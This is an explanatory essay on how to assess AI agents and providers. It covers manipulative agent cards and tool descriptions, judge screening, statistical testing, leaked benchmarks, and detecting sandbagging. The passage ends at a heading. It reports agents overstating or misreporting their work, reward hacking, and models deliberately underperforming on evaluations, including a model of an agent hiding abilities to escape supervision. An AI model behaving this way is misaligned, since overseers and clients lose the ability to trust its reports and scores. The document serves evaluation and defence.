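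Every detail in a report can be true while the conclusion is false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated success, and the largest group of these involved unfinished requirements. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the person who asked for it never received it. The passed tests were evidence about the code, but they didn't show whether it had been delivered.

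### Descriptions written to be chosen

A provider earns money when other agents choose its listing, so it has a reason to write the listing to appeal to the model making the choice. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) showed that small edits to a description, such as a more assertive tone or a claim of active maintenance, can substantially change which tool a model selects.

The wording of an agent's card can affect whether a model chooses that agent. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model choose an agent for 106 flight-booking requests. They copied an existing agent's card and changed one feature at a time. When two names had the same meaning but one was three times as long, the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time. When one card repeated its description three times, they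 chose that card 89.6% of the time. They chose a description with a positive tone over a negative one about 98% of the time. Few providers would describe themselves negatively, but even when the two descriptions were closer in tone, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time. The study tested older models on a single kind of task.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested how praise and checkable information in a tool's description affect whether a model chooses it. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools for a request and saw every pair in both orders. Adding uncheckable superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promises of happy users to one listing raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable technical specification helped about as much as a single superlative. In an exploratory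 test that included other models, adding invented statistics and endorsements to a description already full of praise made almost no difference.

Praise does more harm when it leads a model to the wrong tool than when the two tools are equally good. It never led nano or mini to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the job, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst when at least one of the limits was in a different unit from the request, or when the weaker tool fell only a little short. In 80% of trials with a 300-megabyte file, it chose a praised tool with a 5-megabyte limit over one that could take 2 gigabytes.

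The order of the list mattered even more than praise. When the two listings were identical, both models chose the first more often, by 72 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second in an exploratory test, so no fixed order is fair to every provider.

Wang also compared defences. Putting the limits into structured fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly in 84% of trials when it read ordinary prose without praise. In the exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, while a warning in the model's instructions helped only one. The evidence favours changing what the model reads over telling it to be careful. Wang treats the main results as provisional until blind ratings of the phrases are complete, and they may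 not hold for larger models.

### Screening the cards

Blatant manipulation seems rare in public agent cards so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people read all 310 valid cards from their search of the internet. The readers labelled 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. They had agreed on 300 cards before discussing them, and all ten disagreements were over whether a card was benign or suspicious. One card, for an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies, had an instruction in the middle of its marketing text for other agents to recommend it first.

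The labels concern only the text of each card, so a careless summariser's card could still count as benign.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then tested nine AI models as judges of the same cards. Each judge ran as a separate instance with no tools or memory, so a card that manipulated the judge could not reach the agent choosing a provider. In the table, "suspect" covers the suspicious cards and the malicious one.

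| Judge | Suspect cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 64.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 17.9% |
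| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 17.8% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 17.6% |

The judges that caught every suspect card also flagged many others. Phi-4 would have rejected 131 honest-looking providers to stop 28 suspect ones. A planner with thousands of candidates might accept that, but the whole search found only 310 valid cards. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two benign cards but missed five suspect ones.

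The researchers made 600 altered cards by adding each of ten kinds of manipulation, one at a time, to 60 benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and flagged one of the 60 originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged none of the originals but caught only 68.8% of the altered cards, so its low rate of false alarms looks less attractive against deliberate attacks. Mistral Nemo, which had caught 27 of the 28 real suspect cards, caught 33.7%, partly because this test counted a card as caught only if the judge gave it the more serious label. On a further set of 260 invented cards, the judges caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. That set contained no benign cards, so a judge that called everything malicious would have scored 100%.

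Screening can also penalise honest providers. It counts unsupported performance figures as manipulation, and A2A has no standard field for the evidence behind a figure. A provider that includes its measured accuracy in the description could therefore be flagged, while a competitor with a vaguer description passes.

### A procedure for reading a claim

The first step is to split the description into separate statements and remove any that no evidence could disprove. A program or a separate model should do this, so that the model choosing the provider never reads the sales text. The choosing model should see the remaining statements for each candidate in the same format and in random order. Ordinary code can convert numerical limits and the job's requirements to the same units and compare them.

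For the summariser, the statements might look like this.

| Statement | Can the client test it? | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The summaries are excellent | No | None, ignore it |
| It accepts contracts of up to 200 pages | Yes, with a long contract that has a known clause near the end | The limit for the version now running |
| It summarises indemnification clauses | Yes, with contracts whose answers the client knows | Results for each type of contract |
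| It is 94% accurate | Only with enough test contracts | The test, who marked it, the number of attempts, the date and the version |
| It read the whole contract | Partly, by checking for clauses throughout | A log of the pages that its software loaded |
| It keeps no copy of the contract | No, though a leak would disprove it | A commitment that the client can check is binding |

The number of attempts matters because a provider can advertise only the best one. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5 try to improve on existing methods in five AI research projects, with three runs at each. It succeeded in one of the 15 runs, where it also beat the solution human researchers had published. A provider could truthfully advertise that this agent had outperformed experts, but a client who hired it on that basis would usually be disappointed. The client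 should ask for the results of every run, including the failures, under the same tools and time limit the agent will have in practice.

For finished work, the client should ask for the exact wording of each clause, a list of the sections covered, and confirmation that the file arrived where it was needed. A log from the provider's software is better evidence than the model's account of its own work, although a dishonest provider could forge it.

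If the system attaches a probability to its answer, the client should adjust it using the system's record of right and wrong answers. Suppose the summariser gave probabilities for 40 contracts that a lawyer later checked. It was right on 15 of the 20 where it gave at least 90%, and on nine of the 20 where it gave less. The client should then read "at least 90%" from this system as about 75%, and anything lower as about 45%.

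With the earlier payoffs of 100 for a correct summary and −400 for an undetected error, even the confident answers lose money on average (0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25). If the client also has a check that catches half the errors, a confident answer gains 25 on average and an unconfident one loses 65, so the client should use the summariser only where it is confident. The summariser's probabilities were badly inflated, but once converted they can still be used to choose which contracts to give it.

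The sample of 20 contracts is small, so 15 correct answers are compatible with a true rate of about 53% to 89%. The conversion also fails if the provider changes the model, the contracts become harder, or the provider starts inflating its estimates to win work, which payment rules should discourage by making false claims costly. Without any record, the client shouldn't use the stated probability in the calculation. It can use the estimates to decide which of one system's answers to check first, but it has no basis for comparing one provider's 90% with another's 80%.

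## Testing with tasks whose answers are known

A relying party can measure a provider's success rate instead of taking the provider's figure on trust. It sends a set of challenges and counts how many the system gets right. For the planner choosing a contract summariser, the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. Define the class of work, for instance English-language supply contracts of up to 200 pages. Define a correct answer too, for instance one that names the party that pays, the party the clause protects and any cap on the amount.
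2. Draw tasks from that class at random, using contracts the provider can't have seen.
3. Fix the number of tasks and the pass mark before sending anything.
4. Send the tasks in the same format as real work, preferably mixed in with it, so that the provider can't give them special care.
5. Mark every answer against the key. A refusal or a timeout counts as a failure, because the planner needed a correct summary and didn't get one.
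6. Accept the provider, reject it or, if the result is unclear, keep testing under a rule chosen in advance.

A good score shows that whatever answered the test tasks can do that kind of work, but not that it was the provider's usual system. A system may also score badly on purpose.

### How many tasks to set

If a system fails on a share f of the tasks in the class, it gets n tasks in a row right with probability (1 − f)^n. After n straight passes, the planner can rule out any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper bound, f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

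| Straight passes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Reliability supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 14 | 19% | 80% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Mittal estimates that screening adds at most one extra call for each new pairing of provider and task. But a single pass is compatible with a provider that fails 95% of the time. Five straight passes, the stricter threshold in the planner's earlier test, support a reliability of only 55%. That test was still useful because the planner assumed only two kinds of provider, each with a known reliability. Without that assumption, the planner needs 14 straight passes to show that a provider reaches 80%, its break-even point.

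Insisting on a perfect score turns away many good providers. One that is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting 59 out of 59. The planner can tolerate a few failures if it sets more tasks. Allowing one failure in 93 tasks raises that provider's chance of passing to 76%, and allowing two in 124 raises it to 87%. Passing any one of these tests supports 95% reliability, because a provider that is right only 95% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing it.

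The planner must choose the test beforehand. If it lets providers start again after a failure, a provider that is right 95% of the time has a 14% chance of giving 59 correct answers in a row within three attempts, and it will eventually do so if it can keep restarting.

### Stopping early

Sequential testing lets the planner check the result after every answer and stop once the result is clear. The stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. Suppose the planner wants to tell a provider that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. The planner starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875, for each correct answer and by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, for each wrong one. It accepts the provider if the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the score falls to 1/20.

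If the provider is right 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1, so each task leaves the score unchanged on average. A positive score that starts at 1 and behaves this way has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the planner checks it. The planner therefore accepts such a provider at most 5% of the time. Inverting the fractions gives the same 5% limit on the chance of rejecting the 95% provider. *CELEUS* (2026) applies this guarantee to language model evaluation, where an evaluator can check after each result without raising the rate of false rejections.

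The sequential test ends after 18 straight passes, four more than the planner would need with a number of tasks fixed in advance. It takes about eight right answers to offset each wrong one. A fixed test with the same error limits needs 50 tasks and allows five failures. The sequential test needs about 30 tasks on average for the 95% provider and a little over 20 for the 80% provider. Testing takes longest for providers in between. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, likewise warns that the savings depend on difficulty.

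In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for deciding when to stop testing, using nine evaluations with about 2,000 planned trials each. Stopping once the estimate was precise enough, typically to within about 2.5 percentage points, would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. The plans repeated every task ten times, so an evaluator who planned fewer repeats would probably save less. A similar rule saved 80% of the cost in an illustration in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), and the rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) saved about half.

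These methods need the tasks in random order. If the easy contracts come first, the test may stop before it reaches a hard one. Pilditch's tool is also more cautious about stopping when the success rate is below 1%, where it treats its uncertainty as five times larger. An overseer who wants to confirm that a system can't do something needs this caution, since one late success would show that it can.

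### What the sample covers

These figures apply only to the kind of work the planner sampled. Suppose the summariser gets 59 contracts right, but only six of them are long. Six passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% on long contracts, so a client with mostly long contracts has learned little. Running one contract 59 times would be worse, because it would show only how consistently the system handles that contract.

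The planner can guard against gaps by setting a minimum number of tasks for each type of contract. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) used a rule like this when replaying published results to see how soon a partial test would give the same verdict on two agents as the full one. A partial test had to include every group of tasks in rough proportion, reach the wrong verdict at most 5% of the time in each direction, and leave no more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved. This took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, in which agents operate apps, but 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. A shorter version of SWE-bench didn't meet the standard even at 95%. A planner therefore can't rely on a standard percentage, and it needs to allow an "unresolved" result so that it doesn't have to pick a winner on weak evidence.

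Test results also go out of date. Mittal proposes discarding earlier results and testing again whenever the model behind a listing changes, but this works only if the planner learns of the change.

### AgentTrust and the edge of the declared skill

Clients also send agents requests that fall outside their declared skills. AgentTrust, an open-source tool from the software company Red Hat, reads an agent's card, writes test requests from it and checks whether the agent keeps to what the card declares. In *Auditing behavioral compliance*, Yamin Cohen (2026) explains the tool using a weather agent whose only declared skill is looking up current conditions in cities.

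An in-scope probe is a request the skill covers, such as asking a weather agent for the weather in Paris. An out-of-scope probe is an unrelated request, such as scheduling a meeting, which the agent should refuse. A near-miss probe uses the vocabulary of the skill but falls just outside it. For example, a question about how much snow Boston got last winter concerns the weather, but answering it requires historical records.

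A language model grades each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance. If AgentTrust can read the agent's logs, it also checks which tools the agent called. It builds a baseline from the tools the agent uses on in-scope probes, and a language model compares each of those tools with the declared skills. AgentTrust keeps the grade unless it finds one of three violations in the logs.

| Violation | Example | What the logs show | Penalty |
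|---|---|---|---|
| Scope leakage | Asked about hiking trails near Denver, the agent recommends some and adds the weather | It called its declared weather tool for an out-of-scope request | Half the grade |
| Behavioural-textual divergence | The agent politely refuses an unrelated request | It called an undeclared tool before refusing | The agent's whole trust score drops to zero |
| Parametric override | Asked about the weather in Tokyo, the agent describes the general climate | It called no tool and answered from what the model learned in training | The grade for that reply drops to zero |

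In the second case, the refusal would get a high grade, so only the logs show the violation. A planner that hires an outside summariser over A2A doesn't have those logs and can use only the grades for the text. The firm that operates the agent can use both the logs and the grades.

Red Hat found that violations cluster at near-miss requests, but it published no counts, so the size of the effect is unclear. For example, a question about the UV index is close enough to weather that the weather agent is likely to overstep. For the summariser, a near miss might be a question about whether the indemnification clause is enforceable, which calls for legal advice. Such probes only work if the card draws a clear boundary. The weather agent's description covers current conditions, but its keywords include "forecast", so the agent could reasonably answer a question about tomorrow.

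The whole-score penalty is harsh if the grading model makes mistakes. If the model wrongly classes one tool in 50 as undeclared, an honest agent that uses 20 tools has a 33% chance of losing its entire score. Red Hat acknowledges that agents with many tools are hard to assess, because in-scope probes may not exercise all their legitimate tools. AgentTrust covers only single exchanges, and its grading model may share weaknesses with the agent.

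AgentTrust measures compliance rather than accuracy. A summariser that swaps the two parties in an indemnification clause is still summarising the clause, so the planner also needs to test it on tasks with known answers. AgentTrust excludes tool calls that return an error because they reflect the backend and not the agent's conduct, but a client measuring reliability should count the failures they cause.

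### Making hard challenges cheaply

A provider can pass easy challenges and still fail at hard work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that planted 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each. The first set was so easy that leading models immediately scored near the top. Harder errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One paper lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, which a careful reviewer should have noticed was missing. A planner could similarly delete a definition that an indemnification clause depends on, so that the right answer is that the contract doesn't settle the question.

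Planting errors is an easy way to make a test with known answers, because the tester knows where the errors are. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) introduced ten kinds of flaw into real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. Leading models often missed the subtle flaws and had even more trouble explaining what was legally wrong.

To test a summariser, the planner can make two copies of a contract that differ only in which party indemnifies the other. A summariser that relies on the usual pattern will give the same answer for both and get exactly one right, so the planner should count the pair as a single task and require both answers to be correct.

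The planted errors need checking too. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a manual audit of 40 planted errors found that 33 were valid, two weren't errors and five were ambiguous, so a perfect reviewer could score as low as 82.5%. A document can also contain errors that weren't planted, so a reviewer that reports something not on the list may be right. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its own list of 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts.

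A test made only of flawed documents can't measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore includes a clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with subtle, clear and blatant errors. It warns that planted errors may differ from the natural mix. If they do, the sample-size figures may be wrong for real work.

Another method is to start with the answer and build the problem from it. *ToolSpace* (2026) starts with a working chain of tool calls and has a language model write a request that the chain would fulfil, without naming the tools or their order. Software then checks the final state, some intermediate states and the output. It keeps the task only if rerunning the original chain passes every check.

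The planner could start with a table of who pays whom, for what and up to what limit, and have a model draft a clause from it. The table serves as the answer key. A program that produces new tables can supply as many tasks as the planner needs. Similarly, *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) pairs a generator of logic problems with a program that marks the answers.

The model may draft a clause that doesn't match the table. Every competent system would then fail the task, and the planner might mistake a faulty task for a hard one. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this in mathematics by counting a problem's difficulty only after a verifier has accepted both the problem and its answer. For contracts, a lawyer could check a sample of the clauses against their tables.

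The most realistic test tasks are ones somebody has already done, such as contracts a firm's lawyers reviewed last year. The firm must remove confidential details before sending them to a provider it doesn't yet trust, and make sure the system can't find the answers. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of one model's successes on a public coding test came from retrieving the existing fix.

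### When the test has leaked

A model may also know the answers from its training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not had their final rounds of training. Each received a few solved examples from a public test and one new question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other questions from the same test along with their official answers. Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, in one case including a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

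Marking every leaked problem wrong lowered the ERNIE model's average over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The lower figures may understate the models' ability, since a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

Finished agents show signs of the same problem. One task in a test of command-line work asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden marking program checks. On 14.3% of the tasks, it stated apparent hidden rules without being asked, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor.

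In a separate set of 89 coding tasks, changing the requirements or the starting code lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. The lower figure is still the better guide for a planner deciding whether to use the system on new work.

Developers can't prevent this just by deleting the test from the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions may remain. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on that test, partly because every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details. It recommends privately written tests. A private task stops being secret when a provider sees it,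 so the planner should use each one only once and budget for replacements.

### Marking the answers

An answer key can reject correct answers. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 coding problems from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models didn't solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In one case, the marking program required a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

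An answer key can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for the same benchmark by writing plausible but wrong solutions that passed, then adding tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submitted solutions, lowered the scores of the top five agents by an average of 14.56 percentage points, and changed the rank of every agent in the top 30.

If the planner asks for two names and an amount, ordinary code can mark most answers. Free text needs a person or an AI judge to mark it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge sees the question, the correct answer and the system's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Judges that don't see the correct answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026).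 A judge built on the same model as the summariser may also share its mistakes.

Having the judge work out its own answer first helps only when that answer is right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges marked worse when their own answer was wrong, since they could penalise correct answers that differed from it.

The planner can correct for a judge's mistakes if it knows how often they happen. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. The judge passed only about 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the right ones, in some cases because they weren't specific enough. With this judge, a provider that is right 95% of the time would appear right only 81% of the time and would almost never get 59 passes in a row.

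If the judge passes a share b of right answers and a share a of wrong ones, the true success rate is (observed rate − a) / (b − a). Here that gives (0.809 − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032) = 95%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into its estimates and lets them vary between types of output. A lenient judge is more dangerous, because if it passes half of all wrong answers, 59 straight passes rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

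More judges don't necessarily help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible gain on one of three datasets.

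Ten judges marking 100 answers don't provide 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems in one experiment showed a significant difference when they counted every vote, but not when they counted each item once. They recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. For the planner, this means paying a lawyer to mark some of the summaries.

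### Work without an answer key

Some work, such as advice on whether to accept an indemnification clause, has no single correct answer, but the planner can still test parts of it. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a testbed for agents' use of citations that checks whether a source supports the claim, whether the text reflects the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. The planner could run the same checks on the passages an adviser cites from the contract.

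Checking the steps of a solution can be easier than producing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models were more accurate at judging the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematical problems than at writing them. But an adviser can get every checkable step right and still recommend a bad deal. Mittal concedes that where nobody can build a credible challenge, a protocol may be unable to distinguish good providers from bad ones.

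### What tests cost

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what it cost in June 2026 to run three leading models once through each of five agent benchmarks. The totals ranged from $64 to $2,270. SWE-bench Verified cost between $1.43 and $1.87 per task, so 59 tasks would cost about $84–110 and 299 about $430–560. On another coding benchmark, the most expensive model cost $12.48 per task, or about $3,700 for 299 tasks. Writing the tasks and marking the answers cost extra.

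Testing also takes time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent at Meta whose 519-question test takes about three hours. The paper evaluates adaptive testing, which uses the answers so far to choose the next question. The simplest form picks questions the agent has about an even chance of getting right, because nearly certain passes and failures reveal little. With 200 questions, the paper's best adaptive method estimated the full score to within about 1.0 percentage point on average, compared with 1.8 for randomly chosen questions.

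The adaptive method used 287 earlier runs to determine how hard each question was, and a planner meeting a new provider wouldn't have those runs. The straight-pass formula also doesn't apply to questions chosen this way, because they aren't a random sample of the work. Meta used a simpler method, a fixed set of questions spread across the range of difficulty. With 200 questions, it was off by about 1.4 points. A fixed set is convenient for a company testing its own agent, but an outside provider could learn the questions.

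Shi and colleagues save money by ending tasks early. Their program predicts from an agent's actions so far whether it will succeed, and stops the run when its confidence in the prediction is high enough. This removed 13–26% of the steps in three benchmarks, and the predictions were right 89–97% of the time. The method needs records of other agents attempting the same tasks and access to each step of the run, so it suits an overseer with logs better than a planner that sees only the final summary. A predictor that is wrong 5% of the time can help rank agents, but it can't show that an agent fails less than 5% of the time.

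## Detecting a system that hides its abilities

A test measures what a system does, which matches what it can do only if the system tries. A pass normally shows that the system has the ability, but a failure has three common explanations: the system lacks the ability, the tester gave it poor prompts or tools, or the system is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Repeating a test keeps improving an estimate of reliability, but it can't fully distinguish a system that lacks an ability from one that hides it. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 30% chance that its contract summariser could break into the store that holds other clients' contracts. Suppose also that a summariser with this ability has a 20% chance of being one that always hides it, and otherwise succeeds in half its attempts. One failed attempt lowers the 30% to about 20%, and ten lower it to 7.9%. A thousand more would leave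 it at 7.9%, because the only capable systems still failing would be those that always hide the ability.

Hidden abilities are a problem for overseers who have to rule out a dangerous ability, and also for a relying party whose provider gains from a low score. For example, a firm might pay the same fee for every contract and send the longest ones to the system with the best results. If the provider pays for the computing time, it earns more when its system looks just good enough for the short ones. A provider may also want its system to look weak if the firm supervises weak systems less closely.

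In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging in AI models as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. They showed that leading models could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. That year, several groups also trained "password-locked" models, which underperform unless a password appears in the prompt. These models are useful for studying detection because researchers can use the password to see how much ability a model is holding back.

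In those studies, researchers had told the models to sandbag or trained them to do it. Researchers saw less sign of it elsewhere. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no overt signs of sandbagging in its recent tests of leading models, and Anthropic wrote that humans would notice the sandbagging it saw in models at the time. Neither statement covers the much stronger models released since.

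### Why a rational agent would score low

An agent can have a reason to sandbag without being instructed to, if a high score would make it lose something it wants. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that goes through 50 tests of dangerous ability. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Here each action's reward is also its test score, so the agent wants to do what the evaluators are worried about. If its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators withdraw it and it loses all its rewards, including those it has already collected. If the total stays below the threshold, they release it and it can act without supervision for a further period.

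The value of a strategy is the expected reward during the tests plus P × T′ × μ, where P is the probability of release, T′ is the number of unsupervised steps afterwards, and μ is the average reward from the agent's favourite action. In the paper's numerical example, the most dangerous of five actions scores 78.4 on average and the weakest scores 2.4. If the limit is 200, an agent that always picks the most dangerous action will usually reach it by the third test and end up with nothing. An agent that always picks the weakest has about a four-in-five chance of staying under the limit. If release brings 100 unsupervised steps worth 7,840 in total, holding back is worth more than 6,000 on average.

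An agent's best strategy for hiding its abilities can include showing them in early tests. With a lenient threshold of 1,000, the agent picked the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tests, then switched to a mixture of weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it had to switch sooner and use the weakest action more.

Dyer and colleagues also built a statistical test that compares how likely a series of scores would be from this agent and from one that could perform only the weakest action. In simulations with a threshold of 500, the test distinguished the two agents almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100 and 100 unsupervised steps to follow, it was almost useless, because a strict threshold restricts a capable agent so much that its scores look like an incapable agent's. Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the threshold is or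 how much freedom it would have after release.

The statistical test needs an exact description of how both kinds of agent would behave, which nobody has for a language model. An agent that knew about the test could also depart from the predicted strategy. The model behind the test is more useful as a guide to incentives. The provider of the contract summariser has a similar incentive to hide the system's abilities if a good score brings it harder work for the same fee.

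### Clues in the answers

A system must be able to identify right answers to avoid them consistently. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gets 25 right on average and has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the system identified many of the correct answers and avoided them. This check requires only the system's answers and a reliable answer key.

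Clinicians use the same reasoning to identify people who feign impairment. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Below-Chance Blindness* that most of those people don't score below chance, so an ordinary low score doesn't rule out feigning. A system that could answer 90 questions correctly but deliberately answers only 40 would also go undetected.

In April 2026, Cacioli tried the method on three small models after instructing them to underperform. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. None of the 12 scores fell below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

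When told to underperform, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly gave the same answers as before. Llama-3-8B did get worse, but mainly by favouring the letters E and F whatever the question, which pulls a score towards chance and not below it. When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the least likely answer, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%, so both were able to avoid right answers even though the instruction to underperform hadn't led them to do so.

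Llama's habit of favouring certain letters was itself a clue that it was sandbagging. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), measured how evenly the models spread their answers over the ten letters. The measure, normalised entropy, is 1 when a model uses every letter equally often and 0 when it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was told to sandbag, and it chose E 51.2% of the time. Rotating the options, so that E stood for a different answer, barely changed this. When E was correct, the model was right 72.1% of the time, compared with its average of 38.0% when answering honestly.

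The measure takes little effort to run, but the evidence for it comes from a single model, because only one of the three complied with the instruction. Nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would cause a false alarm. A more capable model may also choose its wrong answers based on their content, and then its answer letters would look normal.

Failing easy items while passing hard ones is another warning sign. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated each item's difficulty from the responses of many models, then looked for models with improbable patterns of results. Set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the test caught 80–100% of the models that changed their behaviour only on one topic or after a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of those that changed their behaviour throughout, because they looked like ordinary models performing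 at a different level. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these models.

However, the items in this study were harmful requests, and the "sandbagging" models had instructions to be as cautious as possible, so they were hiding a tendency to comply rather than a skill. The method should also work for tests of ability, but a planner would need results from many other systems on the same contracts to know which contracts were easy.

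### Asking the same thing twice

A system that doesn't understand a question tends to be confused in the same way however the question is worded. If it is sandbagging, or only pretending not to understand, it has to choose how to look weak each time, so its answers may be less consistent. *Same Question, Different Lies* describes a way to measure this inconsistency, called cross-context consistency. The tester asks each question in several paraphrases, turns the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and averages the distances between them. This doesn't require access to the model's internals or examples of sandbagging.

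*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) reports that this method caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false-alarm rate. If one system in ten sandbagged and those rates held for whole systems, about 60% of the flagged systems would be sandbagging, and so would nearly 4% of those that passed. The method is therefore accurate enough to decide which systems deserve a closer look, but not to accuse a provider or rule out a dangerous ability.

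The same paper shows how easily a detector can seem to work when it doesn't. A lie detector trained on embeddings caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. In another approach, a trusted model rated how suspicious each answer was. It tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious, so it would penalise a system that was simply weak.

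A tester can also change the apparent purpose of a question. *Playing Dumb* asks about the same biological knowledge once in the style of an exam and once in casual conversation. When three models, including GPT-5.2, were sandbagging, their accuracy differed by at least 50% between the two forms. *Propensities Please* (2026) asks the same question with and without a preceding note that high scorers will lose the ability. It points out that underperformance is relative to an ability the tester may not know. These comparisons avoid that difficulty, but they fail if the system realises that the casual question is also a test.

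The firm could compare the summariser's results on contracts marked as tests with its results on similar contracts in the normal flow of work. If the two sets were equally hard, better results on the ordinary contracts would be good evidence that the test score understated the summariser's ability.

### Looking inside the model

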